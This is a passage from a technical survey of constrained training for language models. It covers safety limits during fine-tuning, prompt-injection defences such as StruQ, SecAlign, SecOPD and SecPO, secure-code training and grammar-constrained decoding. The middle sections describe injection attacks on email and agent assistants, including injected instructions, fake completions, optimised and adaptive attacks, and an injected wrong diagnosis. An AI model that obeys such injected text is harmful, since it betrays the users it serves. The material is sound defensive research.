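The chance constraint kept the rate of harmful answers at 36%, close to the reference model's 35%, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 64%. But accuracy reached only 27% with the constraint, compared with 63% for plain fine-tuning. The 27% is ten points above the reference model's accuracy, but only about what the model had before safety training. The results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 points for accuracy and 5 for harmful answers.

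Safe LoRA and AsFT were about as safe but left the model worse at mathematics than the reference. SaLoRA offered no protection here, but this result may not apply to the original method. Entesari and Fazlyab describe their version of SaLoRA as removing a safety direction from the gradient, whereas Li and colleagues' original filters the adapter's output.

SafeGrad is the strongest competitor to the chance constraint if some extra harm is acceptable. When 5% of the data were harmful, SafeGrad reached 62.3% accuracy and left 41.5% of answers harmful, while the chance constraint reached 39.5% accuracy and left 38.6% harmful. A developer with mostly clean data who chose the chance constraint would lose 23 points of accuracy to reduce harmful answers by three points. On Llama with half the data harmful, SafeGrad matched plain fine-tuning's accuracy of about 36% and left 82.4% of answers harmful,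 while the chance constraint reached 26.8% accuracy and left 79.4% harmful.

The two classification tasks look more favourable. On SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B, the chance constraint reduced harmful answers from 54.6% to 34.0%, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. However, the original model already scored 91.5% on SST-2 and 100% on AG News, so there was little or nothing to learn.

The method's advantage grew with the share of harmful data. On SST-2, raising that share from 5% to 50% increased harmful answers from 42.5% to 54.6% under plain fine-tuning, but only from 31.1% to 34.0% under the chance constraint.

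Each training step took about twice as long as in plain fine-tuning, because the method needs a second gradient for the safety examples. SafeGrad took about 2.4 times as long and AsFT 3.7 times, while Lisa added almost nothing. A primal-dual version of the chance constraint avoids the second gradient. On Qwen-3.5-4B, its accuracy was within two points of the original's on all three tasks. It gave harmful answers more often on GSM8K (38.0% compared with 30.3%), but the paper reports no spread for this comparison, and a gap of that size could be due to the choice of seed.

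### A relative constraint preserves the reference model's faults

The constraint limits how much worse the model gets than its reference, so its value depends on how safe the reference is. In these experiments the initial safety training made only one of the three models safer. Entesari and Fazlyab also repeated the experiments with reference models produced by Antibody, a 2026 defence with its own safety-training stage. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with ranges over the three tasks:

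| Model | Original | Usual reference | Fine-tuned from it | Antibody reference | Fine-tuned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43% | 35% | 34–36% | 20% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 55% | 54–55% | 22% | 34–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 79% | 78–79% | 43% | 54–64% |

With the usual references, the method held each model near its starting level, as intended. For Llama, that level was 79% harmful answers, because the initial safety training had raised the rate from the original model's 55%. Plain fine-tuning on the harmful data then raised it to about 90%, a smaller increase. It is unclear why the safety training made Llama less safe. Possible causes are that its learning rate was 50 times higher than in the later fine-tuning, and that a response labelled safe need not be a refusal. None of the reported runs used the original model as the reference, although it would have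 been the obvious choice for Llama and the larger Qwen model.

(The absolute levels also depend on the test. Guo and colleagues found unsafe answers to only 6.2% of harmful instructions for the same original Llama model, with different prompts and a different judge.)

The Antibody references were much safer, and starting from them made the final Llama and larger Qwen models safer. But this time the final models were less safe than their references, with harmful answers rising by 12 to 22 percentage points. The smaller Qwen model ended up about as harmful as it did with its usual reference.

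Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on their safety examples doesn't capture all the safety that Antibody adds, and that a reference with a lower loss may need a smaller $\tau$. They don't report the share of safety examples whose loss rose by more than 0.1, so it is unclear whether these models broke the constraint or met it and became more harmful anyway. A model can meet the constraint and still become more harmful because the constraint concerns the probability of fixed safe responses, while the test measures the harmfulness of what the model writes. A provider that uses a relative constraint therefore needs to test the reference model for harmful answers before training, and the finished model against an absolute limit.

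## Security constraints against prompt injection and insecure code

A security constraint against prompt injection has to cover the worst input an opponent could write, because the opponent chooses the input and can keep trying until something works. A limit on harmful answers to a fixed set of requests doesn't do this, because it treats those requests as draws from a distribution.

### The worst injection in a set

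Let $x$ be an email, $a$ an injection that an attacker adds to it, and $F_\theta(x,a)$ the probability that the assistant follows the injection. If injections came from a fixed distribution $P$, an average constraint would do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\left[F_\theta(x,a)\right] \le \alpha$$

Against an attacker who can choose any injection from a set $A$, the constraint needs a maximum inside it:

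$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a \in A} F_\theta(x,a)\right] \le \alpha$$

Suppose $A$ contains 1,000 wordings, and for each email the assistant always follows two of them and ignores the rest. The average rate is 0.2%, well below the company's limit of 1%, but the worst-case rate is 100%. An attacker who doesn't know which two wordings work and tries 800 at random succeeds with probability $1 - 0.998^{800}$, or about 80%.

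Attack examples added to the training data are only a sample from $A$. Training on them lowers the average loss on wordings the developer thought of, with a fixed weight set by the examples' share of the data. Testing also covers only a sample, so the highest success rate among the injections tried is only a lower bound on the worst case over all of $A$.

Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, puts the maximum into the objective. At each step it searches for the input with the highest loss $\ell$ and trains on that:

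$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a \in A} \ell(\theta, x, a)\right]$$

The search takes a lot of compute for language models. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) estimated in *SecAlign* that running a strong search at every step would take thousands of GPU hours, even on the small Alpaca dataset. They and others therefore began with fixed attacks.

### StruQ: separate channels and ordinary cross-entropy

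Databases once had a similar problem. A program would join a command and a customer's input into one string, so a crafted input could change the command. The remedy was to send the command and the input separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models in two parts.

The first part is an ordinary program that assembles the model's input. It marks off the instruction, the data and the response with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens. It repeats this until none remains, since deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another.

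The second part is training. Chen, Piet and colleagues start from a base model and the Alpaca dataset. They leave a random half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they add an instruction from a different example to the end of the data field. Many Alpaca examples have no data field and are left as they are, so most of the dataset stays unchanged. In about half of the attacked examples, a fake response precedes the injected instruction, as if the original task were already finished. The target response $y_w$ is always the correct answer to the original instruction, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on that answer, where $x$ now stands for the whole input, including any injection.

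For the email assistant, the company would add an injected line to some of its training emails and leave the JSON object unchanged.

Chen, Piet and colleagues tested the method on 208 examples with a harmless injection that asked the model to print a set phrase. The table gives the share of examples in which the model did so:

| Attack type | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
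|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Wording found by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The defence had little effect on usefulness. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against an older OpenAI model went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. But the defence weakens steadily as attacks differ more from those in the training data, as expected when the training attacks cover only a small part of the set $A$.

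### SecAlign: lowering the probability of the injected answer

Minimising cross-entropy on the right answer only indirectly affects the probability of answers that obey an injected instruction. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ possible answers of $L$ tokens. If training raises the probability of one exact answer from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$, almost all of the remaining probability could still lie on answers that obey the injection.

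SecAlign therefore trains on a second answer, $y_l$, which responds to the injection. Simply adding $\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ to the loss would push this answer down, but the logarithm falls without limit, so training could keep lowering the total long after the answer had become impossible. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues note that such a loss tends to produce incoherent text. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead:

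$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The weight on each example's gradient is $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, if the log probability of the injected answer falls by 50 and that of the other answer is unchanged, $m$ is 5 and the weight is 0.007. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the margin at which it becomes negligible doesn't correspond to any particular attack success rate.

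The data need no human labels. The injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, so that example's response serves as $y_l$.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared both defences on five models. Each cell gives the result without a defence, with StruQ and with SecAlign:

| Model | Strongest fixed attack | Strongest optimised attack | AlpacaEval2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59 / 2 / 0% | 89 / 27 / 1% | 67.0 / 70.7 / 69.2% |
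| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51 / 0 / 0% | 97 / 45 / 8% | 85.4 / 80.8 / 85.9% |
| Llama-7B | 75 / 0.5 / 0% | 97 / 60 / 14% | 55.5 / 54.6 / 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 89 / 4 / 0% | 95 / 41 / 1% | 72.2 / 72.2 / 72.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 90 / 0 / 0% | 98 / 43 / 9% | 69.5 / 68.8 / 68.9% |

On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the injected answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. At either value, sampling those exact answers is practically impossible, so the difference matters only if it indicates that similar answers have also become less likely, as the attack results suggest.

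SecAlign lowered the MMLU scores of two models by two to three points, a loss that win rates on general instructions did not capture. Results on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 examples with a different injection in each, show why developers should consider security and usefulness together. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, StruQ allowed at most 2.1% of one kind of attack to succeed, compared with up to 11.0% for SecAlign. But the StruQ model also failed to carry out many of the legitimate instructions, and its answers beat the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign.

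### A defence that stopped the model from working

The worst loss of usefulness appeared when *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it on AgentDojo, where a model uses tools to complete banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 0%, but this may be partly because the model did so little: the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

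SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo is the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign therefore puts the injection at the start of the data in about half of the examples. It also replaces the dataset's old responses with the model's own answers to the clean input and to the injected instruction alone.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | SEP attacks that succeed |
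|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Own answers, injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Varied positions, answers from GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign (both changes) | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

GPT-5's answers were probably better, but training on them gave a weaker defence. Only this model, which often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same ones, completed more tasks with the defence than without it. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered the completion rate by one to two points. It also made the 70B model better at treating commands as text. The model correctly rewrote 78.9% of sentences that were themselves instructions, compared with 19.8% before.

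A developer who sets a threshold for task accuracy should measure accuracy on the kind of work the model will do. The SecAlign model that had almost stopped using tools lost only 5.5 points on AlpacaEval2.

### Training against stronger attacks

Attackers who adapt their injections to a defended model almost always defeat earlier defences of this kind, and they defeat the best recent ones in a noticeable minority of cases. Two 2026 follow-ups to Meta-SecAlign attribute its weakness to different parts of its training.

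Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, blame the use of one label for a whole response. An assistant might summarise an email correctly and then obey the injection in its last sentence, and such a reply is neither a good example nor a purely bad one. SecOPD lets the model reply to the attacked input and scores each token separately. The score of token $z_t$ compares the original model, given the clean input, with the current model, given the attacked one:

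$$A_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, z_{<t})$$

If the original model gives a word of the summary a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.5, the score is +0.18, and training makes the word slightly more likely. If the first word of the sentence that follows the injected instruction has a probability of 0.001 under the original model and 0.4 under the current one, its score is −6.0. The clean input is available only during training, when the developer has added the injection and knows what to leave out.

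Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way and compared it with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each reply a single score:

| Training | Fixed attacks on SEP | Adaptive attack on SEP | Fixed attack on AgentDojo | Mean usefulness on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
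| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The difference on the adaptive attack is far too large to be noise. On AgentDojo, SecOPD's advantage over Meta-SecAlign is about eight cases in 949, and GRPO did better than both but lost much more usefulness.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, make two other changes. The first concerns the reference model in the DPO loss. DPO penalises distance from the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, and that behaviour is exactly what the defence is supposed to change. SecPO uses the undefended model's probabilities for the clean input instead. If an injection shifts the undefended model's preference towards the injected answer by $\Delta$, measured in log probability, the new margin is:

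$$m_{\text{SecPO}} = m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta\Delta$$

The direction of each example's gradient stays the same, but its weight changes. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a shift of 50, the starting weight is 0.993 instead of 0.5. For the weight to fall to 0.007, the log probabilities must move apart by 100 instead of 50. Examples on which the injection has a strong effect therefore get more training, while those on which it has little effect are weighted almost as before.

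The second change is adversarial training. For every example, an automated search tries 240 injections against the current model and keeps the most effective one for the update. This approximates the maximum in the min-max problem, whereas StruQ and SecAlign used a fixed attack. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. Chen, Peng and colleagues then reused the injections from that run to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight GPUs.

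| Model and measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, strongest of three adaptive attacks | 100% | 95.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean usefulness | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, strongest of three adaptive attacks | 100% | 94.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive attack on AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mean usefulness | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

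Adversarial training reduced the success of the three adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The search-based tests allowed up to 800 attempts per example, more than three times as many as in training, so some of the remaining successes may be injections that the shorter training search would have missed. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in seven of 80 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 16% on its success rate if the cases are independent draws. This bound applies only to that attack with the number of attempts used.

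For fixed attacks on SEP against Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, the three 2025 and 2026 papers report success rates of 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9%, so small differences between papers mean little. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner co-wrote all five papers on these defences, but the attack that reached 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign came from another group. Both 2026 papers report that figure, so the failure of the older defence is well supported. The low rates for SecOPD and SecPO so far come only from their developers. Meta-SecAlign also had single-digit rates when it first appeared, although its developers already warned that adaptive attacks would get through.

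### No threshold in the training loop

None of these methods uses an explicit threshold during training. Developers choose the loss and its settings in advance and measure the attack success rate after training. SecPO comes closest to a worst-case constraint because it searches for the worst injection, but it doesn't adjust training based on whether the search's success rate exceeds a limit.

A developer could add a step after each round that runs the search on a separate set of emails and records the share $\hat{q}$ on which it succeeds. The step would then raise a multiplier on the security loss if $\hat{q}$ is above the limit $\alpha$ and lower it if $\hat{q}$ is below.

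The search misses some successful injections, so $\hat{q}$ tends to be too low, and the multiplier could stop rising while the model still breaks the constraint. The company's 1% limit also looks currently unachievable. If training cannot get the injection success rate below 12% against a determined attacker, the multiplier would grow until it damaged the summaries.

### Training for secure code

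When a user asks a model for ordinary code, an attack usually comes later, as hostile input to the finished program. The program is secure only if no such input can do harm, so code security, like resistance to prompt injection, is a condition on the worst case. A security scanner checks for known patterns and a test suite tries particular inputs, so both can miss a weakness.

Training can use pairs of programs that differ only in a security flaw. Take a program that looks up a customer by name. The insecure version joins the name into the database command, and the secure version passes it separately. Most of the tokens are the same in both, and penalising the whole insecure program would also penalise the parts that work. The loss therefore covers only the set $D_s$ of tokens that are specific to the secure version and the set $D_v$ specific to the insecure one:

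$$-\sum_{t \in D_s} \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t \in D_v} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y^v_t \mid x, y^v_{<t})\right)$$

The second sum adds 1.61 to the loss for an insecure token with a probability of 0.8, but only 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.1. It can't fall below zero, so making an already very unlikely token even less likely barely reduces the loss. SafeCoder, a 2024 method, combines a similar loss with training on ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's general ability. This is a soft constraint, so it doesn't limit the share of generated programs that are vulnerable.

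Developers have to measure that share alongside functional correctness, because an empty file passes every security scan. Suppose two models each write programs for 100 tasks (invented figures):

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the security scan | 65 | 94 |
| Work correctly | 80 | 40 |
| Work correctly and pass the scan | 50 | 36 |
| Work correctly but fail the scan | 30 | 4 |

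The scan alone makes B look far better, but much of its advantage comes from code that doesn't work. The test suite alone favours A and misses the known flaws in 30 working programs, the programs most likely to reach users. A constrained formulation would set a minimum for the share of programs that work and a maximum for the share of working programs that are vulnerable. In this example, 37.5% of A's working programs are vulnerable, compared with 10% of B's.

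Prompt injection can also cause insecure code. Peng and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which injections led coding agents to write patches that worked correctly but contained vulnerabilities. Functional tests alone would not have caught these vulnerabilities.

### What limits outside the model can secure

Training can make the model less likely to follow an injection, and permissions limit what it can do if it follows one anyway. If the email assistant can read messages but has no tool for sending them, it can't forward the inbox, whatever an attacker writes. If a separate program lets it send mail only to addresses the user has approved, it can't forward the inbox to anyone else. These limits apply to every injection in $A$, including untried ones, as long as the program enforcing them works correctly and the attacker can't bypass it.

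StruQ's filter gives a narrower guarantee of the same kind. It can ensure that an email never contains the reserved tokens that mark an instruction, but the model may still obey a sentence that it correctly received as data. All of these defences also assume that the application can separate trusted text from untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in a document, the instructions it should follow and those it should ignore arrive through the same channel.

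A developer can block generated code from accessing the network or sensitive files when it runs, so that a flaw the scanner missed does less damage.

Permissions can't protect the content of an action that the model is allowed to take. In one test case from Chen, Peng and colleagues, the user asked for a diagnosis and the attacker injected an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. The assistant was supposed to give a diagnosis, so a rule about permitted actions would not have blocked the attack. In 481 cases where the injection was similarly close to the task, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% of the time against SecPO. The same kind of attack could make the email assistant return a false summary or mark an urgent message as needing no reply, even if it has no tools.

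## Format constraints in training and in decoding

No program can check that an assistant will resist every injection, but a parser can check a format exactly and in milliseconds. For many formats it can also read an unfinished output and list the tokens that could validly come next, so developers can enforce the format while the model is generating. (Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Mastery*, call any requirement that a program can verify by rule "hard", which is yet another use of the word.)

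The email assistant's output can fail at three levels. A schema is a machine-readable list of an object's required fields and their types.

| Level | Example of a failure | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The closing brace is missing | A JSON parser |
| Schema | The reply field contains the text "yes" instead of true or false | A schema checker |
| Content | The object marks an urgent email as needing no reply | A comparison with the right answer |

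### Formatted examples and format checkers

Training on correctly formatted examples is soft enforcement. It makes braces, field names and the right types more likely, and for a two-field object it may be nearly enough. Complicated schemas are harder. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 public schemas, nested almost 17 levels deep on average. They compared fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning that used a schema checker as the reward. The table shows the share of correct outputs from Llama-3.1-8B:

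| Test | Before training | Formatted examples | Schema checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schemas | 64.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Extra rules in field descriptions, such as phone number formats | 33.1% | 46.6% | 78.7% |
| Text with characters that JSON requires to be escaped | 12.0% | 60.6% | 69.9% |
| Average | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |

The checker's advantage may come partly from weak examples, because Lu and colleagues found no method that produced valid objects for the complex schemas at scale. Training with a checker needs no examples, since the model writes the outputs to be checked.

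Training against a checker that has no gradient, such as a schema checker, relies on sampled outputs. Lu and colleagues generate several outputs for each schema and compare each one's score with the mean score of the others. A pass/fail score gives no signal when all the outputs fail, which is likely when the schema is hard for the model.

Partial credit reduces this problem. Lu and colleagues score an output by the proportion of its tokens that are correct. In shorter runs on Llama-3.2-3B, a pass/fail reward raised the average from 28.5% to 31.2%, and adding partial credit raised it to 35.6%. Adding comments instead of partial credit, so that the model reasons about the structure as it writes the object, raised it to 44.9%. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a coarser scale: 1 for JSON that fits the schema, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 for anything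 else. With token-level scoring, an object with one missing brace may get almost full marks and still be useless to the program that reads it.

Format training also affected other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU questions answered in JSON fell from 71.8% to 67.0% after training on examples, but only to 70.7% after training with the checker. On a test of tool calls, the 8B model scored higher after training with the checker (70.1%) than on examples (52.7%), but the 3B model scored higher after training on examples (64.1%) than with the checker (57.0%). Training with the checker is clearly better for producing valid output for these schemas, but the evidence that it is better for the underlying tasks is mixed.

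### Constrained decoding step by step

Even the best of these models failed on one output in five. Constrained decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the system selects each token. Suppose the assistant has just written the name of the reply field and a colon:

1. A parser works out where the text so far stands in the grammar. The next item must be the value of the reply field.
2. The parser lists every token after which a valid output is still possible. Leaving spaces aside, these are "true" and "false".
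3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the model gave 0.60 to a quotation mark, 0.30 to "true", 0.05 to "false" and 0.05 to everything else, "true" now has probability 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 and "false" has 0.14.
4. The decoder samples a token from these new probabilities, and the parser moves to the next position.

If $M(y_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens after the text $y_{<t}$, the masked probability of an allowed token is:

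$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in M(y_{<t})} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The method needs the model's probabilities at every step. Services such as OpenAI's didn't reveal these, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out the method for their customers. By early 2025, OpenAI accepted a developer's schema and enforced it on its own side, according to *Think Inside the JSON* (2025).

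Masking adds little time when the software is efficient. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two tools on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines averaged 2 to 5 seconds per schema, with a maximum of 19.5 seconds, and slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models.

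### What the guarantee leaves open

If the parser and the mask are correct, every output the model finishes is valid. In Chavan's tests, 79% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema without a mask, depending on the model, and 100% did with either masking tool. The tests used only 14 tasks, all written for the study, so 79% means 11 out of 14.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran a much larger test with six open-weight models and four formats. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON, and from 55.7% to 92.2% across all four formats. Truncation may be one reason these shares fell short of 100%. The mask ensures only that a valid ending remains possible, so an output that reaches the token limit (8,192 in this study) may stop in the middle of an object. The length constraints that Dhillon and colleagues used in training would not prevent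 this, because they limit only the mean length.

Some constrained decoding tools don't support every rule a schema can contain. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six of them on about 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in their coverage. A mask can't enforce a rule the tool doesn't implement, so a developer should still run a separate schema checker on the finished output.

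Output can match the required format and still be wrong. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to call one function to search the web and another to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Masking can also correct content that is nearly right. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, and masking made them write the correct numbers instead. Chavan reports that XGrammar raised Llama-3.2-1B's average content score from 0.77 to 0.99, while an unmasked model three times its size scored 0.78. However, the scores are consistent with a rule that gives every invalid output zero for content, and only six of the 14 tasks had expected values to compare outputs against. Much of the reported gain in content is therefore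 the gain in validity counted again. For this reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures the accuracy of values alongside schema compliance.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid output. Suppose the model starts an output with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. It then produces a valid output 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

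| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid output afterwards | Product | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Half of the valid outputs the model generates without masking start with A, but masking raises this share to 90%. Both first tokens have some valid continuation, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. After A, the decoder has to force continuations that the model would rarely have generated.

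To match the model's own valid outputs, the decoder would have to weight each token by the chance of a valid ending after it:

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{valid}) \;\propto\; p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \Pr(\text{valid} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Masking replaces the last factor with 1 if a valid ending exists and 0 if none does. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. If the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit, the 17 valid strings should each have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

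The distortion can make answers worse. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's most probable next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The most probable allowed word is "real", which leads to "real disaster", although the grammar also allows the correct answer, "major success".

### Corrections and their cost

The simplest exact correction is to generate whole outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. In the example with A and B, 18% of outputs are valid, so each valid one takes 5.6 attempts on average. If only one output in a thousand were valid, it would take a thousand attempts on average, which is impractical.

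Other methods learn from failed attempts. ASAp, a method from 2024, records where the grammar ruled out the model's likely continuations and lowers the probability of those paths in later samples. Özgü and colleagues train a small corrector called SHIM once for each grammar. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask, label each valid or invalid, and use them to train SHIM to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's state, the unfinished word and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. If the model gave tokens A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, perfect estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 would make both products 0.09, so each token would get its correct share of one half.

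Özgü and colleagues compared the methods using Mistral-7B and 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The first column of figures is the KL divergence from the model's own valid outputs, averaged over the grammars:

| Method | Mean KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
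| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp did poorly because it was limited to 100 samples per grammar and approaches the right distribution only gradually. On database queries, whose grammar is much larger, it needed about 84 minutes for a single output, while SHIM took three to four seconds. Plain masking was closer to the target than SHIM on one of the four database queries.

These figures measure closeness to the model's own valid outputs, and that closeness helps a user only if those outputs are good. Tuccio and colleagues tested two sampling corrections on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each generating ten times as much text as plain masking. When the task was to find names in news text, one correction raised the score from 0.43 to 0.51 and the other raised it to 0.58. Both corrections lowered the score for translating English into a written notation for sign language,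 from 0.34 to 0.30 and 0.24.

### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in set formats and found that models reasoned significantly worse in set formats, generally more so when the formats were stricter. The study prompted a dispute about whether the decline is real and whether masking causes it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Ray in which strict schema enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points.

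Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, then with a request for a format, and then with the same kind of request and a mask. The schemas had a field for reasoning before the answer, so the models always had room to work. These are the results for JSON, averaged over the three tests:

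| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when asked for JSON | Change with JSON and a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, average | 61.5% | −5.1 | −7.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The open-weight models lost 7.2 points, 5.1 of them from the request for JSON, before any mask was applied. Lee and colleagues conclude that better masking can recover only a small part of the loss. Their averages support this, but the mask did more harm on some tasks. On mathematics in JSON, the open-weight models lost 6.6 points from the request alone and about 11 with the mask added.

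The three newer closed models lost no accuracy with JSON, so a format doesn't have to lower accuracy, though four closed models are too few to say whether this is general. A mask for a less familiar format could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics accuracy fell by 59 points when a mask forced it to write XML, another structured text format, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as a promise to solve the problem. Asking for XML without the mask lowered its accuracy by less than three points.

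Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Raspanti and colleagues in which masking improved accuracy at translating sentences into formal logic, where a malformed formula is a wrong answer. The findings for and against masking rest partly on different measures. To isolate the effect on reasoning, Lee and colleagues counted a right answer even if its format was invalid, but such an answer would be no use to a program that rejects invalid output. Over all four formats, the open-weight models were right 57.3% of the time without the mask and 55.7% with it. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of outputs would be both valid and right without the mask, and 51% with it.

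The drop in accuracy seems to come from shortened reasoning. Structured answers were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single pass, and lowered it in two. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens. Hidden reasoning before the answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. The email assistant may not need either method, because its task is closer to extraction than to mathematics, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller drops on simple extraction.

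### Fine-tuning and masking together

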